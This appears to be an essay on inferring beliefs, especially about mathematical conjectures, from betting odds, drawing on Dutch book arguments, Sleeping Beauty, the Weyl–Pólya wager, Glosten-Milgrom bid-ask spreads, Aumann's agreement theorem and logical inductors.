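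We could avoid all this by asking her which bets she considers fair without making her place any. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach defend the laws of probability this way, identifying a degree of belief with the odds a person regards as fair. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fails for logical uncertainty in particular. Someone may be 50% confident of a claim that she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. She can then work out that 50 cents is not a fair price, because a share is either certain to be worth $1 or certain to be worth nothing, though she doesn't know which.

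David Christensen restricts the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally, so their fair prices match their beliefs. The encyclopedia's objection is that incoherent prices show a fault in a simple agent's beliefs and preferences taken together, which doesn't mean the same beliefs are faulty in someone who wants other things. The more practical difficulty for pricing a conjecture is that no mathematician is a simple agent. Most would care a good deal about a famous conjecture even if they had no money on it.

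### Bets that count only if she loses

Even a simple agent's betting odds can differ from her beliefs. In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006), Bradley and Leitgeb describe an agent who is offered a bet on heads after a fair coin toss. The bet uses real money if the coin landed tails and forged money if it landed heads. She knows this but can't tell real notes from forged ones, so she learns nothing about the coin from the offer and should still think heads is 50% likely. Yet she should refuse to bet on heads at any odds, because she can lose real money but can win only forged money, so her price for heads is $0.

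Another of their examples gives a price between $0 and 50 cents. If the coin lands tails, she receives two real offers to bet on heads, one after the other. If it lands heads, she receives one real offer and hallucinates the other, in a random order. Whenever an offer seems to arrive, she is in one of four equally likely situations:

| The coin | The offer | Chance | Result of betting $1 on heads at even odds |
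|---|---|---|---|
| tails | real, the first | 25% | −$1 |
| tails | real, the second | 25% | −$1 |
| heads | real | 25% | +$1 |
| heads | hallucinated | 25% | 0 |

On average she would lose 25 cents. To break even, she would have to win $2 for each dollar she risks, which means a price of 33 cents for heads. She still has no reason to think tails is more likely than heads.

Bradley and Leitgeb devised these cases in reply to an argument about the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and a fair coin decides whether she will wake once (heads, on Monday) or twice (tails, on Monday and Tuesday). A drug makes her forget the first waking. Christopher Hitchcock argued in 2004 that on waking she should consider heads only one-third likely. If she bets at even odds, a bookie can offer her £15 on tails on Sunday and £10 on heads at each waking, and she loses £5 either way:

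- With heads, she loses £15 and wins £10.
- With tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice.

Bradley and Leitgeb accept the calculation but say that it only shows which bets she should refuse. She is offered a bet at the second waking only if she is going to lose it, so she should want better odds on heads even if she still thinks heads is 50% likely. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, agrees that betting odds and degrees of belief can differ for people who are unsure where or when they are, and suggests that the odds, rather than the degrees of belief, then guide rational action. That may be right about how to act, but it makes odds even less useful for finding out what someone believes.

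A more ordinary contract can have an effect similar to that of forged money or hallucinations. Suppose a number theorist bets on a conjecture, and both sides get their money back unless somebody settles it within ten years. She thinks the conjecture is 90% likely to be true. If it is true, she gives a proof a 10% chance of appearing in time, and if it is false, she gives a counterexample a 50% chance (the numbers are invented).

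- The chance that it is true and someone proves it in time is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%.
- The chance that it is false and someone refutes it in time is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

The bet counts only in these cases, so her fair price is 9/(9 + 5), or about 64 cents. She isn't confused, unlike the people in the philosophers' examples. But someone who took her price as her probability would underestimate it by 26 percentage points, because the bet is more likely to take effect if the conjecture is false.

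Her own bet can also affect the outcome she is betting on. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* points out that a person's belief in a claim can differ from her belief that it would be true if she bet on it. A bet can affect whether anyone proves the twin prime conjecture by 2040, though not whether the conjecture is true. If she buys 100,000 shares that pay on a proof by that date, she may decide to spend the next few years working on one, or pay someone else to. The price she would accept for that many shares reflects the chance of a proof given that she holds them, which may be higher than the chance she assigned before anyone offered her the bet.

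### Are hasty odds her real beliefs?

All of these procedures assume that she has a probability to report. A critic of Bayesianism may doubt that she does. When someone asks her about a conjecture, she probably consults a feeling such as "very likely" or "fairly likely" and turns it into a number. She might feel that A is very likely, and that B and "A and B" are both fairly likely. Such feelings come in only a few grades, so there is nothing wrong with having the same one about both. But if she translates "fairly likely" as 70% both times, she implies that there is no chance that B is true and A is false, which she probably doesn't believe.

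She can fix this inconsistency by changing one of the numbers. But she knows too many logical relations between claims to check them all, so she expects to keep finding more inconsistencies. The critic concludes that the numbers she reports are not even approximately her beliefs.

A Bayesian can reply that her real beliefs are her betting odds at each moment, however messy, and that repairing a leak is ordinary learning. Suppose she prices two claims at 70 cents each without thinking about how they are connected:

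- A: infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.
- B: infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 4.

If she treats them as independent, her probabilities are:

| | B is true | B is false |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 49% | 21% |
| A is false | 21% | 9% |

Then she notices that A implies B, which rules out the case where A is true and B is false. The probabilities of the remaining cases total 79%, and dividing each by that total gives 62% for A and 89% for B. This is the usual rule for learning from evidence, and it correctly lowers the probability of A and raises that of B.

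The critic can object that the table never described her state of mind. To fill in the cell for "A without B", she would have had to ask herself how likely that was and would have seen at once that it was impossible, so it is more accurate to call the cell blank than to say it held 21%.

Worse, the repairs can produce absurd confidence. Suppose she adds claims with "at most 6", "at most 8" and so on, gives each a starting probability of 70%, as if they were independent, and then rules out every combination in which one claim is true but a later one is false.

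| Number of claims | The first, "differ by 2" | The last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 62% | 89% |
| 3 | 59% | 95% |
| 5 | 57% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 57% | 99.99% |

By the tenth claim, she is almost certain that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 20, although all she has learned about primes is which of these claims imply which others. Even if she starts every claim at 50% rather than higher, the first of ten ends up at 9% and the last at 91%.

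The Bayesian can say that she should have allowed for how the claims were chosen, as with the selective prover that Demski described. If she sees only one long chain of implications, she should suspect that other claims would have moved her prices back. That is fair, but she could also come across such a chain by chance while thinking on her own, and the Bayesian still has to give her a practical way to allow for it.

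Expecting further leaks doesn't seem enough to show that 70% isn't her belief. A logical inductor's prices can leak too, as long as its forecasts don't keep showing the prices of new claims moving in a particular direction. The same test works for her. If she can predict that an hour's thought would raise her price for "at most 20", she should raise it now, and her 70% was only a first reaction to the wording. If she can't predict which way the corrections will go, 70% is a reasonable summary of her thinking so far, and she can express her doubts about it with a wide gap between bid and ask.

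Often she doesn't need a precise number. To accept a bet on the claim at even odds, she only needs to know that she thinks it more likely than not, and she may have no doubt about that even if she can't choose between 70% and 85%. The critic can accept this use of probabilities because it takes only one comparison, not a coherent set of numbers for everything she might think about.

### Weyl's bet with Pólya

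A famous wager between mathematicians shows how little we can sometimes infer from a real bet. According to the encyclopedia article *Hermann Weyl*, Weyl and George Pólya made the bet at a gathering of mathematicians in Zürich on 9 February 1918. Weyl predicted that within 20 years mathematicians would realise that notions such as the real numbers were totally vague. Gurevich, who came across the bet in 1995 and published an English translation, dates it to 1917 in *Platonism, Constructivism, and Computer Proofs vs. Proofs by Hand*.

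We know much of what Weyl thought about the real numbers from what he wrote at the time. One principle he criticized was that every bounded set of real numbers has a least upper bound, the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. (For the numbers whose squares are less than 2, it is the square root of 2.) Weyl accepted only sets whose definitions met certain restrictions. *The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic* (2016) describes how he warned in his 1918 book *Das Kontinuum* that the existence of such bounds for arbitrary sets was "in no way secured" in his system. In 1921 he went further, writing that the principle "must certainly be abandoned" (quoted in *In 1955, Paul Lorenzen clears the sky in foundations of mathematics*, 2024).

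These writings are better evidence of his opinion than the bet, because the bet concerned what other mathematicians would come to think. He could have been certain that the real numbers were a vague notion and still have expected his colleagues to keep using them happily. Such a bet measures his confidence in his argument combined with his confidence that they would listen.

Accepting one side of a bet doesn't reveal a probability either. If the stakes were equal and Weyl cared only about winning them, we could conclude that he thought his prediction at least 50% likely, but not whether he thought it 55% or 95% likely. He surely cared about more than the stakes, since he would gain far more in reputation than he could win from Pólya if mathematicians came round to his view. Like the number theorist who quotes 33 cents, he therefore had reason to want better odds than his belief alone would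 justify, so taking the bet for profit would suggest that he was quite confident. But people also make friendly bets to advertise an opinion, in which case he might have accepted odds worse than his belief justified.

Weyl could also influence the result of the bet. Soon after *Das Kontinuum* he adopted the intuitionism of L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected parts of standard mathematics that don't rest on explicit constructions. Weyl announced a "revolution" in an article that, according to *Hermann Weyl*, did far more to spread intuitionist views than Brouwer's own writings. This is the interference problem again, although Weyl would presumably have campaigned for intuitionism without a bet.

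Weyl's own position changed before the 20 years were up. *Towards a New Philosophical Perspective on Hermann Weyl's Turn to Intuitionism* reports that he found the intuitionist approach "awkward" and retreated from it in the mid-1920s, though he never fully accepted the main alternative and kept wavering for the rest of his life. So even if he had given precise odds in 1918, we could not have learned from them what he believed when the bet fell due.

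We know how the bet was settled only from hearsay. Another copy of the encyclopedia article *Hermann Weyl* says that the people present reportedly declared Pólya the winner and that the logician Kurt Gödel disagreed. If the story is true, it isn't clear why Gödel disagreed. He may have thought that Weyl was right about the real numbers, or that most mathematicians had come to agree with Weyl. Only the second would have been a reason to declare Weyl the winner.

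## When another party's willingness to bet is evidence

In de Finetti's game, the opponent must know no more than the person who names the price. Suppose instead that a man tosses a fair coin, looks at it without showing anyone, and offers to bet on heads at 90 to 10. This amounts to offering 90 cents for a share in heads.

The reasoner he approaches thought a moment ago that heads was 50% likely. If she still thinks so, she should sell him the share, because she expects to gain 40 cents. If she doesn't want to sell, she must now think heads is at least 90% likely. She has to bet or update, and can't sensibly refuse while keeping her 50%. (This leaves aside ordinary reasons to decline, such as disliking gambling or doubting that he will pay.)

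Under the rule, she only has to respond sensibly to the offer the man makes. In de Finetti's game, she would have to post a price of 50 cents and let him choose a side, which would give him 50 cents.

If she refuses, she commits herself to an opinion about this toss, though she can still think the coin is fair. Similarly, someone who won't sell a share in "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" for 90 cents presumably thinks that this digit is a 7, but she need not think that sevens are unusually common in pi.

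### Why mathematics invites the problem

A stranger who wants to bet on the 87,653rd digit of pi may already have calculated it, since anyone with a computer can do that, unlike looking up the winner of next year's election.

He may also have built the question from an answer he already knew. Suppose he multiplies two 300-digit primes, shows her the product and offers to bet that the smaller factor ends in 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so 25% is a reasonable guess for her. No known method would let her factor the number on an ordinary computer, but he knows the factors because he chose them.

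Proofs can stay private too. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, before he announced a proof in 1993. If he had offered someone a large bet on the theorem in 1992, that person would have had reason to suspect that he knew something they didn't.

There is no risk that the other party already knows the answer when nobody could have worked it out. For example, a reasoner can safely offer to buy or sell, for 10 cents, a contract that pays $1 if the Ack(4,4)th digit of pi is a 7, though nobody could ever settle that bet.

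### Pricing a bet with a stranger

Suppose she thinks a particular digit is 10% likely to be a 7 and wants to quote prices to a stranger. She assumes the following (the numbers are invented):

- There is a 20% chance that he has computed the digit. If he has, he buys a share if it is a 7 and sells one if it is not.
- Otherwise his decision has nothing to do with the digit. He buys 10% of the time, sells 10% of the time and declines 80% of the time.

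If she met 1,000 such strangers, each interested in a different digit, she would expect these results:

| The stranger | Digit is a 7 | Digit is not a 7 | Total | Proportion that are 7s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buys | 28 | 72 | 100 | 28% |
| sells | 8 | 252 | 260 | 3.1% |
| declines | 64 | 576 | 640 | 10% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The first row comes from counting the strangers who make each choice. For the 100 digits that are 7s, the 20 strangers who have computed the digit all buy, and so do 10% of the other 80, which makes 28 buyers. For the 900 digits that are not 7s, the only buyers are 10% of the 720 strangers who haven't computed the digit, or 72. So if a stranger buys, the chance that the digit is a 7 is 28/100, or 28%. If he sells, it is 8/260, or about 3.1%. If he declines, it is 64/640, which is still 10%, because people who have computed the digit never decline.

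She should therefore ask 28 cents for a share and bid 3.1 cents. If she instead bought and sold at 10 cents, she would on average break even against the strangers who know nothing and lose 18 cents to each one who has computed the digit. Her average loss across all strangers would be 3.6 cents each.

### Different odds from one set of beliefs

Since she asks 28 cents for the claim, she bids 72 cents for its negation, and her two bids add up to about 75 cents. Someone who read the bids as probabilities would conclude that she had left 25% of the probability unassigned.

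But the three revised values average back to her original opinion when she weights each by the chance of the stranger's response:

0.10 × 28% + 0.26 × 3.1% + 0.64 × 10% = 2.8% + 0.8% + 6.4% = 10%.

All her quotes come from the same table, which is an ordinary probability distribution over what the digit is and what the stranger does. Odds can therefore be coherent even when they depend on who wants to bet and on which side.

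The same calculation provides a test. Let r stand for each thing the other party might do. Her revised odds fit her original ones only if

P(claim) = the sum, over every r, of P(r) × P(claim given r).

Suppose she revises to 28% when a stranger buys but stays at 10% if he sells or declines, perhaps because she regards anyone who sells to her as doing her a favour. Her average is then 0.10 × 28% + 0.90 × 10% = 11.8%, which is too high. A bookie who knows her plan and nothing about pi can make money from this:

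1. Before the stranger decides, the bookie buys a share in the claim from her for 10 cents. He also sells her 0.18 of a share in "the stranger will buy" for 1.8 cents.
2. If the stranger buys, the bookie sells the share in the claim back to her for 28 cents and pays her 18 cents on the other bet.
3. If the stranger doesn't buy, the bookie sells the share back for 10 cents and owes nothing.

The bookie gains 1.8 cents either way. This is Lewis's argument for conditioning again, with the stranger's decision as the thing she learns.

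She can make a rougher check without assigning probabilities to the stranger's responses. Her original price has to lie between her lowest and highest revised prices, so she can't plan to raise it whatever the stranger does. If she keeps records, she can also check whether about 28% of the shares she sells at 28 cents pay out.

### The spread on a stock exchange

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) derives quotes like these for a stock exchange. The specialist is a dealer who posts a bid and an ask for one stock. Anonymous customers arrive one at a time, and each can buy one unit, sell one or leave. Some know more about the stock than the specialist does, while others trade only because they need cash or have savings to invest.

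The specialist sets his ask at what he would think the stock was worth after seeing a customer buy it, and his bid at what he would think it was worth after seeing a customer sell it, so he never regrets a trade just after making it. Glosten and Milgrom showed that a gap between bid and ask arises even if dealing costs nothing and the specialist makes no profit, because he has to recover from ordinary customers what he loses to informed ones. Economists had usually attributed the gap to the costs of dealing.

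The digit example works the same way. Among the 100 strangers who buy at 28 cents, the 20 who know the answer gain 72 cents each, or $14.40 in total. The other 80 pay 28 cents for shares that are worth 10 cents on average, so they lose $14.40 in total.

*Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (2020) explains that a dealer's expected profit should be zero because traders would exploit a dealer who expected to lose, and competitors would undercut one who expected to gain. A mathematician quoting odds to a stranger may have no competitors, in which case she can ask for more than 28 cents, the lowest price at which she doesn't expect a loss.

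Her quotes depend heavily on how likely she thinks it is that the stranger has done the calculation.

| Chance that he has computed the digit | Her bid | Her ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 5% | 6.8 cents | 14.5 cents |
| 20% | 3.1 cents | 28 cents |
| 50% | 1 cent | 55 cents |
| 100% | $0 | $1 |

*Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) takes as an axiom that the spread widens as the informed fraction grows. A second axiom, about breaking even, makes the spread a linear function of that fraction. The digit example fits this if we calculate the fraction separately among those who buy and those who sell. Strangers who know the answer make up 20% of her buyers, so her ask moves 20% of the way from 10 cents to $1. They make up 69% of her sellers, because most digits aren't 7s, so her bid moves 69% of the way from 10 cents to $0.

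The 20% is the weak point. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) remarks that it is not very realistic to assume the dealer knows the share of informed traders. For a bet on digits, she can at least consider how long the calculation takes and whether someone would bother to do it. For an open conjecture, she would have to guess how likely the stranger is to have an unpublished proof.

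### What a run of bets reveals

Strangers buy 28% of the time when the digit is a 7 and 8% of the time when it isn't. Each purchase therefore multiplies her odds on the claim by 28/8, or 3.5, and each sale divides them by 3.5. If several strangers bet on the same digit, and each independently has a 20% chance of having computed it, four purchases in a row raise her probability from 10% to 28%, 58%, 83% and then 94%. A purchase followed by a sale returns her probability to its starting value.

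If the digit is a 7, purchases will eventually outnumber sales and the price will climb towards $1; otherwise the price will fall towards $0. Glosten and Milgrom prove more generally that the opinions of the specialist and the traders converge as trading goes on, provided that purchases and sales both remain reasonably likely. The spread also closes eventually, but in the digit example it first widens to 48 cents after one purchase, because the specialist is less sure at 28% than she was at 10%.

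They also prove that trade prices form a martingale, which means that the expected next price always equals the latest one. After a sale to a stranger at 28 cents, the next trade is a purchase at 58 cents about 38% of the time and a sale at 10 cents about 62% of the time, so its average price is 28 cents. This resembles the condition that a logical inductor's price should match its forecast of its later price.

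This works only if the dealer can see whether customers are buying or selling. *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom* (2026) considers a market maker who learns this only through a noisy signal. As the noise increases, both quotes move towards the original estimate, and the spread disappears when the signal carries no information. In the digit example, the dealer would then quote 10 cents for both buying and selling, and lose 3.6 cents per stranger.

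Trade can also stop. Suppose strangers who haven't computed the digit refuse to pay more than 20 cents. At any ask up to 20 cents, the chance of a 7 given a purchase is still 28%, so she expects to lose. At any higher ask, only people who know that the digit is a 7 will buy, so she owes $1 on every sale. She therefore breaks even only at an ask of $1, and nobody gains by paying that.

Glosten and Milgrom point out that after such a breakdown the market stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way, because without trades the specialist learns nothing about what they know. They suggest that everyone might be better off if the specialist could lose money on some trades and recover it on others. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) similarly notes that when a program sets prices in a prediction market,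 too wide a spread discourages trade, so the program learns little about what traders believe. A reasoner who wants to learn about a conjecture might therefore quote a narrower spread than the calculated one and treat the expected loss as the cost of the information.

### When both sides know something

In the digit example, only one side has private information. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, considers two people who may each know something the other doesn't. To explain why people hesitate to bet on events whose probability they don't know, he argues that they may just be allowing for the chance that the other person knows more. Economists had proposed that people dislike this kind of uncertainty for its own sake.

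He opens with Frank Ramsey's warning that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter his state of opinion". He then quotes a second passage, which suggests that people who accept bets against someone may have better information than that person does, or may even know the outcome.

In Morris's example, an outsider sets the price of a bet between two people, and the bet takes place only if both accept it. Each person has a starting opinion that the other knows, plus a private signal between 0 and 1 that tends to be high if the claim is true and low if it is false. A signal of s multiplies a person's odds on the claim by s/(1 − s), so a signal of 1/2 is no evidence.

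Suppose the price is 50 cents, the prospective buyer starts at 75% and the seller at 25%. In equilibrium, the buyer accepts if his signal is 1/2 or higher, and the seller accepts if hers is 1/2 or lower. A buyer whose signal is exactly 1/2 stays at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, on his own evidence. But the bet only matters if the seller also accepts, so her signal must have been low. A low signal is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, which cuts his odds to even. He is therefore only just willing to pay 50 cents for a share he would value at 75 cents on his own evidence.

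With signals like these, Morris finds that the two will bet only if the buyer's starting odds are more than four times the seller's. If the buyer starts at 50% on a conjecture, the seller must start below 20%, whatever price the outsider chooses. If their opinions differ by less, each side's suspicion of the other prevents the bet.

A better price can make a bet worse. Suppose someone will sell a share in a conjecture at 30 cents if he has refuted it or has only a weak hunch against it, but will sell at 29 cents only if he has refuted it. Any share he sells at 29 cents is worthless, though one at 30 cents may be worth buying. Morris shows that this can happen whenever there are only finitely many possible signals, and gives smoothness conditions under which each person has an ordinary bid and ask.

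### Agreeing, and refusing to trade

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with the same starting probabilities cannot agree to disagree. If two such people's current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge between them, the probabilities must be equal. (A fact is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.)

Suppose Ann and Bob both start by treating the ten possible values of a digit as equally likely. Ann has worked out whether the digit is odd, and Bob has worked out whether it is above 6. Each knows which question the other has answered, but not the answer. The digit is 7.

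Ann has five possible values left for the digit and says that a 7 is 20% likely. Bob has three left and says 33%. Bob now knows that the digit is odd, because Ann would have said 0% if it were even. Ann now knows that it is above 6, because Bob would have said 0% if it were 6 or lower. Both are left with 7 and 9, so both move to 50%. This is higher than either of their original estimates, so averaging those estimates would have been a mistake.

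This works because each can tell exactly what the other's number implies. Two mathematicians who put the twin prime conjecture at 40% and 70% can infer much less from each other's numbers. They may not have started from the same probabilities, and neither can work out everything that might have led the other to her number. Aumann's theorem assumes reasoners who see all the consequences of what they hear, which is close to logical omniscience, and someone betting on mathematics lacks that.

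In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the no-trade theorem. Roughly, if people share the same starting probabilities and have no reason to trade except their private information, they won't trade at all, because each would take the other's willingness as bad news. Glosten and Milgrom apply this to their own model, in which the specialist would set a spread wide enough to prevent every trade if private information were the only motive for trading. In the digit example, removing the strangers who buy and sell at random raises the ask to $1 and lowers the bid to $0.

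A mathematician who finds someone willing to bet on a conjecture should therefore ask what else might explain the offer. The bettor may enjoy betting or want to advertise his confidence. He may be insuring himself, like the number theorist whose savings depended on the conjecture. Or he may have started from different probabilities, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The more plausible these explanations are, the less the offer should change the mathematician's own probability for the conjecture.

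### People who disagree should already have bet

Betting itself gives a different argument for a kind of agreement. Suppose one mathematician thinks a conjecture is 30% likely, another thinks it is 70% likely, and neither changes her mind. A bookie pays the first 31 cents for a share that pays $1 if the conjecture is true, then sells it to the second for 69 cents. Each mathematician expects to gain from her own trade, but together they lose 38 cents to the bookie whether or not the conjecture is true.

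The two bettors could have kept the bookie's profit by trading directly with each other at 50 cents. On this view, two people who know that they disagree should already have bet with each other until neither wanted another share. Any bookie who arrived afterwards would find them quoting the same price.

Traders can reach a common price without sharing a belief. The two mathematicians in the previous section traded until both valued a further small share at 60 cents, but one still thought the conjecture was 90% likely and the other 30%. An observer who saw only their prices might think they had agreed all along.

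Someone can also be half of a pair that loses money without having any reason to revise her opinions. Suppose a fool with unlimited money accepts every bet at any odds. A bookie can then make a Dutch book against the fool and any second person together, however sensible the second person's prices are. The second person might have a reason to bet with the fool herself, but she has no reason to change her prices. The Dutch book argument has more force for people with common interests, such as partners in a firm, because they share the loss and can agree on trades between themselves before they deal with outsiders.

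The argument that people who respect each other's information won't bet is compatible with the argument that people who disagree should, because the two mathematicians can respond to a disagreement by either updating or betting. If each treats the other's opinion as evidence and can work out what it implies, they may reach the same probability and have nothing to bet on. If neither thinks the other knows anything she doesn't, they can bet until their prices meet. They can't justify keeping different prices while refusing to bet, unless the expected gain is too small to make a bet worthwhile.

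### The danger of updating on every offer

Rischel (2019), in *Bets and updating*, warns against changing one's odds too much in response to an offered bet. Someone who accepts too many bets will lose money to people who know more than she does. But if she refuses every five-cent bet and adopts the odds of the person offering it, she becomes very easy to fool, even though she is hard to exploit by betting.

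The table of strangers suggests a partial remedy, which is to revise only after a trade. Suppose a bluffer wants her to believe that the digit is a 7 but hasn't computed it. If she revises to 28% whenever someone says he would like to buy, the bluff costs him nothing. If he has to buy a share at 28 cents, he loses 18 cents on average, because the share is worth 10 cents on average. By pretending to be four different strangers, he could push her from 10% to 94%, but he would expect to lose about $2.23.

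That is still cheap if her opinion matters to him. She can allow for this by including bluffers in the table. If 5% of strangers always buy and 20% still know the answer, a purchase raises the chance of a 7 to only 22%. The more someone would gain by misleading her, the larger the stake should be before she takes his bet seriously.

Bookmakers have a practical version of this problem. In the discussion below Rischel's essay, the writer gwern observes that they worry constantly about informed bettors but want the bets in order to improve their odds. They therefore hold these bettors to small amounts while adjusting the odds to reflect what the bets reveal. (The bettors find this very annoying.)

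Rischel also gives a harder case with two superintelligences, Omega and Omicron. Both can predict the outcome of an election and how she will respond to any offer. Omega mainly wants her money, so it looks for a losing bet she will accept. Omicron mainly wants her to hold false beliefs about the election, so it looks for a bet she will refuse but that will push her opinion in the wrong direction. She receives an offer and doesn't know who sent it.

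If she is inclined to accept, the offer probably came from Omega and she will lose. If she is inclined to refuse and update, it probably came from Omicron and the update will mislead her. Rischel concludes that she should neither bet nor update. She would then think the bet is probably very good but not want to take it, which the rule of betting or updating forbids.

One reader replied that predictors this good would foresee that she would neither bet nor update, so they would never approach her. Another suggested that she also ask how likely each of them was to have sent the offer. Both replies point to the coin example's assumption that the man would have made his offer however she was going to respond. If he chooses the offer by predicting her response, the chance that the claim is true depends on her policy. She then has to compare whole policies, including which offers each would attract,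 rather than just evaluate the bet in front of her. Most strangers who want to bet on a digit of pi can't predict her, but the table needs another column for a bluffer who can.

### Outside bettors against a logical inductor

A logical inductor posts a single price for each sentence. This is safe inside the simulation because MarketMaker can compute what the traders would order at each price before it sets one, whereas a stock exchange specialist has to guess what the next customer will do. The price therefore already reflects whatever the simulated traders' willingness to bet reveals.

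Suppose the market also accepts bets from people outside the simulation at the posted prices, and these bets don't change the prices. If an outsider's method takes polynomial time and his orders vary continuously with the prices, some trader on the list has an equivalent method. By definition, then, he can't make unlimited gains at limited risk.

The continuity condition matters because an outsider can see the day's price before betting on "this sentence costs less than 50 cents on day n". He gains about 50 cents every day with very little calculation, as a simulated trader would if its orders could jump as the price changes. This seems to follow directly from the definitions, although Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss such outsiders. It suggests that a logical inductor should not take outside bets on its own prices for the same day.

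An outsider can also win by spending longer on his calculations. Suppose that on day n the market takes bets on whether the 2ⁿ-th digit of pi is a 7. If no efficient trader can predict these digits, the prices of new claims approach 10 cents. Someone who has computed the digits can then buy or sell at about 10 cents, as the informed strangers could, and gains 18 cents a digit on average, or about $180 over 1,000 digits. If he waits for each bet to settle before making the next, he never has more than about 90 cents at risk, and his gains have no upper limit. The market is still a logical inductor, because the criterion rules out such gains only for efficient traders.

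(People have already computed pi to more than 100 trillion digits, so a bettor with the file could win on each of the first 46 days without calculating anything.)

The market's 10 cents can be the right price for someone with its resources but the wrong price to offer a stranger. Someone using a logical inductor to quote odds could take its 10 cents as her starting opinion, but she would have to supply the 20% herself. The calculation in the table would then give her a bid of 3.1 cents and an ask of 28 cents.

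### If offers become data

The market might learn the 20% if it had data on what strangers do. The following is an inference from the theorems about logical inductors, not a result that Garrabrant and colleagues prove.

The language would need sentences such as "the stranger wants to buy a share in the nth claim". Adding his decisions to the list of proved sentences might not be enough, because the simulated traders take prices as input, not the list. Someone would have to put the decisions into the market, for instance by setting the price of that sentence to $1 if he wants to buy and $0 if he doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues mention, without giving details, that one can give a logical inductor access to randomness by adding one random bit to the market each day. One could presumably add the stranger's decisions the same way.

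Every trader could then pick out the days on which the stranger wants to buy. Suppose that 28% of the claims on those days turn out true, and no efficient rule can find a better pattern among them. If the market kept charging 10 cents, a trader who copied the stranger would gain an average of 18 cents a share. To stop this, the price on those days would have to approach 28 cents. By the same reasoning, it would have to approach 3.1 cents on days when he wants to sell. His record would be enough to bring prices to the figures in the table, even if no one specified how often he does the calculation.

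If the only stranger always computes the digit before trading, the market should eventually charge him nearly $1 when he wants to buy and pay him nearly $0 when he wants to sell. His profits would shrink towards nothing, and so would his reason to compute the digit. If he stopped coming, the price would return to 10 cents, just as prices on an exchange stop reflecting new information when the spread is too wide for anyone to trade.

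The market can use his decision to set the price only if he commits first, but he will usually want to see the price before deciding. It could instead quote a conditional price in advance. If "the digit is a 7 and he buys" costs 2.8 cents and "he buys" costs 10, the ratio gives an ask of 28 cents. But this is circular if whether he buys depends on the ask. Glosten and Milgrom acknowledge the same circularity in their definition and say that it would be hard to prove in general that suitable quotes exist. A logical inductor avoids the problem by requiring orders to vary continuously with the price, but a person may buy at 28 cents and walk away at 29.

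A patient bluffer could build a good record for a million days and then start to mislead the market. The criterion would allow him to succeed for any finite time. He could not do so forever in a way that an efficient trader could detect, because that trader would bet against the market's response to him. This should hold even if he reads the market's prices before choosing each bluff, as long as he follows a program, because he would then be part of a computable process, like the selective prover, and the criterion covers those.
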